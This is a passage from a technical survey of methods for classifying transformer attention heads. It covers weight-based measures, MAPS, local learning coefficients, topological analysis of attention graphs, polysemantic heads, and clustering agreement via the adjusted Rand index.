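The kernel paper tested the measures on 36 heads in GPT-2 small that had labels from the name-prediction circuit or from tests for previous-token and induction heads. It ranked pairs by each measure, checked how early the labelled heads appeared, and scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve. The kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265, compared with roughly 0.25 for a random ranking. The kernel also did better in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B.

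Neither measure was good at finding heads of the same class. The test compared the same type of matrix in both heads, such as query with query, and counted a pair as correct only if both heads had the same label. The kernel's score was 0.047 and the composition score's was 0.013. Pairs with the same label are rare (induction heads account for only 15 of 10,296 pairs), so 0.047 is well above chance, but it is far too low for sorting heads by function.

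The kernel was more useful for deciding what to examine. Head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had unusually strong connections with many earlier and later heads. The researchers guessed that it might relay information from its own position, and they confirmed from its attention patterns that it attends mainly to the current token.

### Singular values of the QK circuit

The singular values of $W_{QK}$ describe a single head. Each value measures how strongly the attention score responds to a particular query direction paired with its matching key direction. If a few values are much larger than the rest, the score depends mostly on a few properties of the two tokens.

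Computing the singular values of $W_{QK}$ doesn't require the full $d \times d$ matrix. If the singular value decompositions of the query and key matrices are $W_Q = U_Q \Sigma_Q V_Q^\top$ and $W_K = U_K \Sigma_K V_K^\top$, then $W_{QK}$ has the same nonzero singular values as the $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix $\Sigma_Q V_Q^\top V_K \Sigma_K$.

Researchers can classify heads by squaring each head's singular values, dividing them by their mean, and clustering the resulting histograms with k-means. In the Qwen3 models, the average histogram in each cluster closely follows a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter $\alpha$ and a scale parameter $\theta$. The mean of a gamma distribution is $\alpha\theta$, and dividing by the mean sets this to 1, so either parameter determines the other. The classes therefore lie roughly along a single line, from heads that rely on a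 few directions to heads that use many directions more evenly. Researchers choose the number of classes, and there is no established link between the classes and what the heads do.

Such a link may be hard to find, because singular values contain no information about which directions a head uses. A head that matches tokens by grammar and one that matches them by position could have identical singular values. Swapping a head's query and key matrices doesn't change the values either, although it would change where the head attends.

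In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, $W_{QK}$ gives the exact attention score only when a token attends to itself. The same problem affects K- and Q-composition scores in Pythia, but not the projection kernel, because rotating a head's keys leaves the subspace they read from unchanged.

### Reading token relations from the OV circuit

The OV circuit can be easier to interpret because its input and output can both be mapped to the vocabulary. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method that tests the token-to-token matrix $M = W_E W_{OV} W_U$, which also underlies the weight-based copying score, against lists of related tokens, such as countries and their capitals.

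For each pair on a list, MAPS checks whether the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's row. The head's relation score is the share of pairs that pass. Elhelo and Geva mostly used $k = 10$, or 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs passed. A random head would score far lower, but a head that meets this threshold can still fail on most of the list. Checking the lowest entries instead identifies heads that suppress a relation.

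They tested 20 relations in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores usually correlated well with the heads' outputs on short prompts. The correlation was 0.85 for capitals, but 0.36 for a word's last letter when the head could attend to the whole prompt.

They also zeroed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

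| Relation | Original | Selected heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed | Other tasks: before → after zeroing selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 → 90 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92 → 63 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91 → 74 |
| Copying | 100 | 68 | 100 | 95 → 88 |

The heads for capitals were necessary for that task and specific to it, at least compared with the other tasks tested. The heads for comparatives clearly had other functions as well.

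MAPS often finds several relations in one head. Elhelo and Geva grouped the relations into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Among heads with at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. These could be polysemantic heads, which carry out several unrelated behaviours.

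The percentages suggest that larger models have more specialised heads, but Llama 3.1 8B also had 11%, despite being smaller than Pythia 12B. Differences in architecture or vocabulary could therefore explain much of the trend. The two Pythia models, which are the closest comparison, showed no change with size.

To look for relations that nobody had listed, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose vectors each head amplified most and found the five tokens to which the head mapped each one most strongly. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps units of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month". In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

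MAPS works less well in early layers, where heads may write information that doesn't correspond to output tokens. It also doesn't examine the QK circuit, so it can give the same label to an induction head and a name mover, which both copy tokens but select them in different ways.

### How sensitive the loss is to a head's weights

The refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely training has determined a head's weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by holding the rest of the model fixed and considering all nearby settings of one head's weights. (George Wang, the first author, is not the Wang who made the communication map.) Let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of settings that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

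$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

Suppose a head has a single weight $v$, whose best value is zero. If the loss rises as $v^2$, the acceptable settings satisfy $|v| < \sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ shrinks this range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss rises as $v^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A low coefficient means many changes to the head's weights barely affect the loss.

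Researchers estimate the coefficient by making small random changes to the head's weights and measuring the average increase in loss. Measuring loss requires text, so the estimate depends on the input, unlike the other measures in this section. The absolute values are uncertain, but Wang and colleagues think the ranking of heads is more reliable.

They studied a model with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks, and measured every head repeatedly during training. For comparison, they also sorted the heads by their attention patterns and by which predictions got worse when each head was ablated. They found two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads, which help complete common token sequences, sometimes with gaps.

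They then clustered the curves showing how each head's coefficient changed during training. In the second layer, all four clustering algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. The clusters in the first layer were less clear. With two clusters, one multigram head fell in the same cluster as the previous-token and current-token heads. With three clusters, the algorithms disagreed about whether to separate that head or the current-token head.

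The paper says the clusters match the behavioural types, but the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. Standard measures of cluster quality didn't help, probably because there were only eight curves per layer. The match is good evidence that induction heads develop differently from multigram heads in this model, and weaker evidence for the other distinctions.

The coefficients' curves over training were more informative than their final values. The final values ranked the heads in nearly the same order as one type of ablation did, and Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently without the training history.

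The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but on computer code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. When the researchers ablated each head in turn, the head with the higher code coefficient mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. It had also developed several thousand training steps later than the other.

### Connections that the weights permit

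The derivation of the coupling coefficient assumed that a writer's input was equally likely to point in any direction, but real inputs favour some directions. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, the amount that reaches the reader depends on $\lVert R W S^{1/2} \rVert_F$, and finding $S$ requires running the model. Two heads can also have a high coupling coefficient even if the writer nearly always attends to the first token and passes on very little.

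Some evidence suggests that models use the connections their weights permit. Wang measured how strongly the activity of pairs of feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small was correlated on ordinary text. The median correlation was 0.31 for pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wang doesn't report the same test for heads.

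MAPS, too, can identify operations that a head's weights permit but the model may not use. Elhelo and Geva found 25 heads in GPT-2 small that implement name copying or a similar operation in their weights but had not been identified in earlier circuit studies. These heads might be active in unstudied tasks, or their QK circuits might rarely select the tokens that would trigger the operation.

A single head may not be the right unit for reading weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into learned components that can extend across all the heads in a layer. Most of the query and key components had nonzero weights in every head, and none was confined to a single head. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that heads share the underlying computations, since a component can have nonzero weights in a head without doing anything important there.

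## Can the topology of attention graphs sort heads?

Topology describes the features of a shape that don't depend on distances or angles, such as the number of separate pieces and loops. Researchers have applied it to heads by treating an attention pattern as a network of tokens and counting its pieces and loops. These counts don't depend on which tokens are involved, so in principle they could group heads that behave alike in different texts or at different positions.

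### From an attention pattern to a barcode

An attention graph has a point for each token and a weighted link between each pair of tokens. Attention has a direction, but the standard topological methods need undirected links, so most studies use the larger of the two attention weights between a pair. In a model that reads from left to right, one of the two is always zero. Subtracting the larger weight from 1 gives a distance, so tokens with a strong link are close together.

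The number of pieces and loops in an attention graph depends on the threshold a link must exceed to be kept, as Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*. Topological methods therefore sweep through the thresholds instead of choosing one, starting with no links and adding them in order of increasing distance. The resulting sequence of growing graphs is called a filtration.

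Betti numbers describe the graph at each stage. The first, $\beta_0$, is the number of separate pieces, and the second, $\beta_1$, is the number of independent loops. In a graph with $V$ points and $E$ links,

$$\beta_1 = E - V + \beta_0$$

Suppose a text has four tokens. The second token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first. The third gives 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to the first, and the fourth gives 0.7 to the third and 0.3 to the first. Any remaining attention stays on the current token. The filtration then runs as follows:

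| Distance | New link | Pieces ($\beta_0$) | Loops ($\beta_1$), triangles empty | Loops ($\beta_1$), triangles filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1–2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2–3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3–4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1–3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last row depends on how the method treats triangles. The link between tokens 1 and 3 divides the four-sided loop into two triangles, which count as two loops in a plain graph. Many methods instead fill in a triangle once it has all three sides, which leaves no loops.

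A barcode records the same history as a set of bars, each running from the distance at which a feature appears to the distance at which it disappears. In the example, three of the original pieces have bars ending at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the last piece has a bar that never ends. When triangles are filled in, the loop's bar runs from 0.7 to 0.9. Researchers usually treat long bars as stable structure and short ones as likely noise.

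If triangles stay empty, a loop never disappears once it has formed. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, show that the Betti numbers then contain all the information in the barcode. Filling the triangles breaks this equivalence, because a loop count that stays at one could mean one lasting loop or several brief ones in succession.

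The links that join pieces form the maximum spanning tree, which is the strongest set of links that connects all the tokens without a loop. The finite bars for pieces have an average length of 1 minus the average weight in this tree, or 0.2 in the example. Dividing their total length by their average length and adding 1 gives the number of tokens, which in the example is 0.6 / 0.2 + 1 = 4. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026) uses this identity to show that a set of features containing both the total and the average also contains the length of the text.

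### Why a path and a star look the same

A perfect previous-token head links each token to the one before it, so its graph is a path. A perfect first-token head links every token to the first, so its graph is a star. Both graphs are trees (connected, with no loops), so with $n$ tokens both have $n-1$ links. If every link has the same weight $w$, both graphs go from $n$ pieces to one at a distance of $1-w$. They therefore have the same Betti numbers at every threshold and the same barcodes.

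The problem extends to most familiar kinds of head in models that read from left to right. Suppose each token after the first puts a weight of $w$ on exactly one earlier token. Following the links backwards from any token leads to the first token, so the graph is connected. With $n$ tokens it has $n-1$ links, and a connected graph with $n-1$ links is a tree. An induction head that attends to "fox" at the final "red" and to the first token everywhere else would therefore have the same Betti numbers as the other two heads.

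Real heads have unequal weights, so their barcodes differ. On "Then red fox and red", the finite bars for pieces average 0.08 for the example previous-token head and 0.11 for the example first-token head. But this difference only reflects how sharply each head attends, and it would reverse if the first-token head were sharper.

Weak links can also separate a path from a star when triangles count as filled. Once the centre of a star has a link to every token, any new link between two outer tokens completes a triangle with the centre, so no loop can form. A path can gain a loop, as in the four-token example. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two BERT heads and the sentence "There is snowing today." One head attends to the next token and produces a path, which gains a loop when the threshold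 drops to 0.05. The other attends to the separator token and produces a star with no loops. The difference comes from weights of around 0.05 rather than from the attention used to name these heads.

Some information about direction is also lost. AlMarri proves this with three tokens in an encoder, each dividing its attention evenly. If every token shifts 0.3 of its attention from one neighbour to the other, so that attention circulates 1→2→3→1, the weights between neighbours become 0.63 in one direction and 0.03 in the other. AlMarri averages the two directions instead of taking the larger weight, and the average is still one third, so the barcode for pieces doesn't change.

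The 2021 study by Kushnareva and colleagues recovers some of this information by adding features that keep the direction of attention. These include the number of directed cycles and of strongly connected components, which are groups of tokens that can all reach each other by following the links. If three tokens each attend to the next in a circle, they form one cycle and one such group. If the third attends to the first two and the second attends to the first, there are no cycles and three groups of one token each, although both graphs are triangles when direction is ignored.

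Even these features can't distinguish a perfect path from a perfect star, because neither has a directed cycle. The features are nearly useless in left-to-right models, where tokens can't attend to later tokens and the only possible cycle is a token attending to itself. Counting how many tokens attend to each token would work much better, because in a star nearly all the links lead to one token.

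The study's other addition does separate the two graphs. It measures how far a head's graph is from a template, such as the graph of a perfect previous-token head. If $E$ and $E'$ are the sets of directed links in the two graphs, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{|E \,\triangle\, E'|}{|E| + |E'|}}$$

where $E \,\triangle\, E'$ contains the links found in only one of them. Keeping only weights of at least 0.5, the two example heads have these distances:

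| | To previous-token template | To first-token template |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| First-token head | 0.88 | 0 |

The 0.33 arises because the causal mask makes the first token attend to itself, which the previous-token template doesn't include. These distances are similar to template scores. They separate the heads because a researcher specified which tokens to look at, and Betti numbers discard that information.

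### Classifying texts

Most researchers have used topology to classify texts, not heads. They run a model on a text, calculate features from every head's graph, and train a simple classifier on all the features together. In the Betti-number study, Kushnareva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each task and measured two Betti numbers at six thresholds in each of its 144 heads, or 1,728 numbers per text. The 2021 study combined Betti numbers with barcode features, directed features and distances to templates, and used them to detect machine-written text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the Betti-number study in the first three rows:

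| Task | Classifier on attention graphs | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence grammatically acceptable? | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| Is a film review positive? | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| Is a text message spam? | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Did GPT-2 Small write a web text? | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Did GPT-2 XL write a product review? | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Did GROVER write a news article? | 63.6 | 62.9 |

So attention graphs contain nearly as much information about these questions as BERT itself can use. Half of the texts were human-written, so guessing would score 50% in the last three rows. GPT-2 and GROVER are both from 2019. In human-written text, more of the attention fell on the maximum spanning tree. Using only the total length of the bars for pieces, a classifier got 82% of the web texts right.

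But it isn't clear that the results come from the topology itself. In the 2021 study, distances to templates did slightly better than barcode features on all three datasets, for example 85.4% against 84.2% on web texts. The features also contained plenty of information about sentence length and grammatical structure but little about meaning.

Cherniavskii and colleagues used the same three groups of features to predict whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On English sentences from the same sources as the training data, their classifier scored 0.725, compared with 0.580 for fine-tuned BERT. On sentences from other sources the gain was much smaller, with 0.565 for their classifier and 0.536 for BERT. In Swedish, the classifier did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Swedish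 BERT.

AlMarri makes the most direct comparison with simpler measures, again on English acceptability. One classifier used ten summaries of each head's bars for pieces, and the other used four ordinary statistics per head: the entropy of its attention, how much tokens attend to themselves, the average largest weight, and how unequal attention is in the two directions. On sentences from new sources, the topological classifier scored 0.438, the one using ordinary statistics 0.508, and BERT 0.545. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two only just includes zero (−0.140 to 0.001), so the bars are probably worse than the simple statistics and very unlikely to be much better. The test didn't include loops or directed features.

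Results outside ordinary text have been mixed too. Snopov and Golubinsky (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps*, looked for security flaws in short pieces of C code. Their best topological classifier was right 65% of the time, against 72% for a fine-tuned code model. It beat the same model without fine-tuning, but that model scored only 45%, worse than random guessing.

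### Which heads are most useful?

These studies classify texts, but several also rank heads by how much their graphs help. In the Betti-number study, a classifier using only the best head's graphs correctly labelled 86.9% of film reviews and 76.4% of sentences judged for acceptability. The second result is a smaller achievement than it seems, because about 70% of the sentences were acceptable and labelling them all that way would score the same. A head that was useful for one task was often much less useful for another.

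Cherniavskii and colleagues ranked heads in more detail using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" For each head, they chose the sentence with the shorter average bar as the acceptable one. With BERT's best head, head 0 in layer 8, this method was right 75.4% of the time, and with the best head in RoBERTa, a similar model, it was right 81.9% of the time. A majority vote of all 144 heads did worse in both models (64.8% for BERT and 74.3% for RoBERTa).

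Choosing a separate head for each of 12 grammatical phenomena raised BERT's average accuracy to 81.7%. This gives a kind of taxonomy of heads by grammatical topic, but the categories overlap, since head 0 in layer 8 was the best head for three phenomena. The researchers needed labelled sentence pairs to select the heads, and they reported the highest accuracy from five runs. A head whose graph changes when the grammar is wrong might be detecting the error, or it might only be responding to the output of earlier heads.

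Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, turned each head's barcodes into small images and trained an image classifier on them. They ranked the heads by how strongly their images influenced the result. The classifier judged grammatical acceptability correctly 81.2% of the time with all 144 heads, 81.0% with the top ten and 82.1% with only two, compared with 80.6% for BERT itself.

Perez and Reinauer removed all but two heads from the classifier's input, but not from BERT, so all 144 heads still contributed to the attention patterns that the classifier received. Their result therefore doesn't show that two heads are enough to judge grammar. They had also fine-tuned BERT on the same task, and the top heads were mostly in its late layers, where the patterns may already have reflected BERT's own classification of the sentence. Leaving out the top heads and keeping the rest also made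 little difference, so the same information was evidently available in many heads.

The three top heads attended almost entirely to the separator token. Perez and Reinauer took this as evidence that such attention is more than the resting position Clark and colleagues had suggested. In a star centred on the separator, each bar measures how strongly one token is linked to it. Tokens that joined at a distance between 0.7 and 0.8 made the classifier more likely to predict "ungrammatical". So an outside classifier can use the small variations in this attention, though BERT may not use them.

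In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) look for heads that reveal unsupported answers by measuring how closely a model's response is tied to its prompt. They set all distances within the prompt to zero, find the shortest set of links that attaches every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens, and add up the distances. If one response token gives 0.8 of its attention to a prompt token and a second gives 0.7 to the first response token, the distances are 0.2 and 0.3, so the total is 0.5, or 0.25 per response token.

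Four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B consistently had higher scores for unsupported answers across three datasets. For Mistral, a detector that averaged the scores of up to ten selected heads ranked an unsupported answer above a supported one 89% of the time on conversational questions but only 60% on news summaries.

Many of the selected heads also ranked in the top 25 of the model's 1,024 heads for copying. Skipping the topological selection and using the four strongest copying heads barely affected the result for Llama on conversational questions (0.89 instead of 0.90), but reduced Mistral's from 0.89 to 0.77. In Llama at least, the topological method seems mostly to select a known kind of head. However, Bazarova and colleagues report that their score beats ordinary attention features when both are used to train a classifier, a more favourable result for topology than AlMarri's.

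### Do heads form topological groups?

Perez and Reinauer came closest to sorting heads by topology. For a given sentence, they calculated how far the features in one head's barcode would have to move to match those in another's. They then mapped all 144 heads using UMAP, an algorithm that places similar items near each other on a plane. They coloured the heads by the pattern types Kovaleva and colleagues described in 2019, such as diagonal and vertical stripes.

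The colours were spread evenly over the map. The path-and-star argument makes this unsurprising, since a diagonal stripe is a path and a vertical stripe is a star.

Some clusters nevertheless recurred across sentences. A cluster of 23 heads for one sentence shared 20 heads with a cluster of 30 for another, whereas two random sets of those sizes would share about five. This overlap is good evidence that a head's topology is fairly consistent between sentences. It is much weaker evidence that the cluster is a meaningful category, because Perez and Reinauer circled the clusters by eye and couldn't find anything the barcodes in this one had in common.

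A different approach treats each head as a point and studies the shape of the cloud of heads. Mason and Anand (2026) did this in an appendix to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They turned each head's attention pattern into a list of numbers, measured the distances between heads in the last 15 layers, and calculated the barcode of the cloud. The pieces in this barcode are groups of heads, not tokens. Recording which heads merge at each distance would be single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly joins the two nearest groups.

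Mason and Anand measured how fragmented the heads were using only the total length of the bars. The total averaged 2.3 for true answers to ordinary questions, 8.1 for plausible fabrications and 12.4 for obvious ones. Text length could explain part of the difference, because distances between whole patterns tend to grow with the number of tokens, and they note elsewhere that fabricated answers tend to be longer. They say their main claims don't depend on this analysis.

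Other studies work with whole layers. *HalluZig* (2026) averages all the heads in a layer before building a graph, so it can't detect differences between heads. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) compares layers in models that concentrate attention on one token with those in models that spread it over several. It puts Llama-3.2-3B in the first group and Qwen2.5-7B in the second, but the average number of loops was zero in the early and final layers of both. A direct measure of how much the graph resembles a star separated the two models better. In the early layers, when only weights above 0.1 counted, it was 0.97 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen.

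A literature search covering 2025 and 2026 found no study that clusters heads by topology and then ablates the clusters. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows why the ablation matters, using clusters of heads that were active together. In the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, the clustering was about three standard deviations stronger than in random groupings. But ablating the heads in the resulting cluster improved the model's predictions, which should have got worse if the heads were working together on something useful.

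## Are the groups separate kinds, and do the methods agree?

Some attention heads fall into distinct groups and have one job each, as labels such as "induction head" and "previous-token head" imply. Many others fall between groups or do several unrelated things. Two ways of sorting the same heads can also give almost unrelated results.

### Gaps and gradients

Four heads in GPT-2 small passed Balogh's test for detecting repeats, and a wide gap in scores separates them from the rest. Induction heads have no such obvious boundary. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic built an interactive tool, HeadVis, to examine how heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 behave across a broad sample of text. They found induction heads at all depths. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers accepted looser matches. Some matched words across languages, and others matched antonyms, family terms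 such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two different lists.

To find out what makes induction fuzzy, they broke attention scores down into features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognisable properties. Suppose the residual stream at position $i$ is approximately $\sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a$, where $d_a$ is a feature's direction and $f_a(i)$ is its strength there. The attention score, before scaling, is then

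$$x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a W_{QK} d_b^\top$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token. For the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", the top pair was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, as a literal induction head would, so all the fuzziness in this head is in what counts as a match in the QK circuit. Since a match can be more or less exact, it is hard to see where literal induction should end and another category begin.

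*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* does distinguish token induction heads from concept induction heads. It ranked all the heads in each model once for copying tokens and once for copying concepts, then ablated heads from each list. The token heads mattered for copying text verbatim, and the concept heads for tasks that depend on word meaning. This is good evidence that heads at the two ends of the range have different functions. But selecting the top heads from two rankings can't show a gap between the groups, and the same head could rank highly on both.

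The "novelty" and "repetition" heads that Pinier and colleagues described also look more like two ends of a scale than two kinds. Across the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation between how well a head matched one profile and how well it matched the other was −0.83. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because attention given to the one unusual element is not available for the repeated ones. Of the 20 heads used to define the profiles, four formed a third cluster that resembled both.

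Even a well-separated cluster may not contain every head with related behaviour. Pomerants and colleagues found such a cluster of induction heads in protein models, but some heads in their cluster that favours certain amino acids also showed attention related to repeats.

### Heads with several jobs

HeadVis's clearest example of a polysemantic head is the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an early-layer head that handles line breaks, split words and years.

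Luger and colleagues checked whether these behaviours were also distinct inside the head. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its outputs were largest. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in the first few components. The researchers had labelled the behaviours using simple rules about the tokens, so the clusters didn't influence the labels.

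We can know that a head handles years without knowing exactly how. When the researchers changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly when the year was between 1000 and 1986, but not when it was later. Neither its attention patterns nor the feature breakdown had revealed this cut-off.

Researchers had found polysemantic heads before. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and also completes acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points". *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) changed how strongly heads attended to related words and found that some could improve translation for several relations, language pairs and grammatical problems. This test shows what a head can contribute when its attention is altered, which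 may be more than it normally does.

Estimates of how common such heads are depend heavily on the method. The weight-based MAPS method found relations from more than one category in 11–38% of the heads to which it assigned any relation. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates about 90% for GPT-2 small. The researchers looked at the ten learned features most strongly associated with each head, and in only 14 of the 144 heads were all ten closely related. They used ablation to confirm one of the other cases, head 2 in layer 10, which mattered more than any other head in its layer on two sets of test sentences, one for each suspected task.

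The 90% figure is probably too high, because a head counts as polysemantic if even one feature seems out of place. The paper acknowledges that some heads may have a common pattern at a level of abstraction that the researchers missed.

### One job described at different levels

For example, earlier work had found that a middle-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions. PCA didn't reveal separate behaviours either, because the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

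The head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it, whether the text was a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-labelling task or a dialogue between two speakers. The feature breakdown initially suggested many jobs because a different set of features was active for each kind of text. Luger and colleagues then took the feature for "correct answer", passed it through the head's key weights, and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which had been almost at right angles to the first one in the residual stream until the key weights brought them together. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the neighbours were about years.

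The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description of the job is too loose to test on every new example.

Another middle-layer head was difficult to describe from ordinary text because its attention mostly involved places and people and followed no obvious rule. Luger and colleagues therefore wrote their own sentences and noticed that the head seemed not to attend between things that belonged together. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

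They tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, although one city wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with 20% expected by chance. The head's weights also fit the rule. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17. The similarity between the head's queries for countries and its keys for cities averaged −0.47 for a country's own cities and close to zero for cities in other countries.

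The head's behaviour on ordinary text was still messy. Some of the examples didn't involve places, and others involved only places in the same region. In one puzzling case, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, while the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. A template score or a comparison of attention patterns would show that the head attended to "a" but not why.

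### The adjusted Rand index

When two methods both sort the same heads into groups, researchers can measure how well they agree by looking at pairs of heads. The Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs that the two groupings treat alike, either by putting both heads together or by keeping them apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for the agreement $E$ that unrelated groupings with the same group sizes would reach on average:

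$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E}{1 - E}$$

Suppose template scores label heads A, B and C as previous-token heads and D, E and F as first-token heads, while a clustering algorithm groups A with B, and C with D, E and F. The two methods disagree only about where C belongs.

Of the 15 pairs, four are together in both groupings (AB, DE, DF and EF) and six are apart in both, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. The labels put 6 pairs together and the clusters put 7 together. If the groupings were unrelated, an average of $6 \times 7 / 15 = 2.8$ pairs would be together in both and $9 \times 8 / 15 = 4.8$ would be apart in both, so $E = 7.6/15 = 0.51$. The ARI is therefore $(0.67 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51)$, or about 0.32.

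Correcting for chance can make a large difference. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example with almost the same Rand index, 0.677, but an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of −0.014, which is no better than chance.

Values between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance* (2019) points out that an ARI of 0.82 for one pair of groupings doesn't necessarily indicate better agreement than 0.73 for another, because the chance level may differ. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows that large groups dominate the ARI. This is a particular problem for heads because so many have no label. In Balogh's sorting of GPT-2 small, the 114 unlabelled heads would account for 97% of the pairs that share a group, so an ARI that included them would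 barely depend on whether another method had found the 16 induction heads.

### Clustering heads by when they focus

Xu used the ARI to compare template labels with co-activation clustering, which groups heads that tend to focus on the same texts. The procedure adapts a method for grouping learned features:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts and choose one position in each. For every head, record the largest attention weight that it gives to any token from that position.
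2. Find each head's median over the 2,000 texts. Record +1 for texts where the head's largest weight is above its median and −1 for the rest.
3. For each head, fit a logistic regression that predicts its state from the states of all the other heads. Averaging the two coefficients for each pair, one from each head's regression, gives a coupling $J_{ij}$ between the heads.
4. Ignore the signs of the couplings and apply spectral clustering, which divides a network into groups with strong internal links.

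The third step fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. If $s_i$ is the state of head $i$ and $h_i$ is a constant, the model assumes that

$$\ln \frac{P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{other heads})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{other heads})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

A coupling is therefore meant to measure the direct link between two heads, after accounting for all the others. The fourth step ignores signs, so two heads that reliably focus on opposite texts can also end up in the same group.

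The method ignores where a head attends, as does the grouping of image-model heads by Książek and colleagues. If a head's largest weights on four texts are 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, its median is 0.6, so its states are +1, −1, +1 and −1. A head with weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.28 and 0.20 would have the same states. The median split also gives a head that always focuses sharply as many −1 states as any other head, so the difference between weights of 0.98 and 0.99 could determine its group.

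Xu compared the clusters with the labels from the six template scores. The synthetic texts were designed to test induction. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or "experts", while the other two models are dense, meaning that every token uses the whole model. The ARIs were:

| Model | Synthetic text | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
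| OLMo 1B | 0.183 | 0.199 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.202 | 0.350 |
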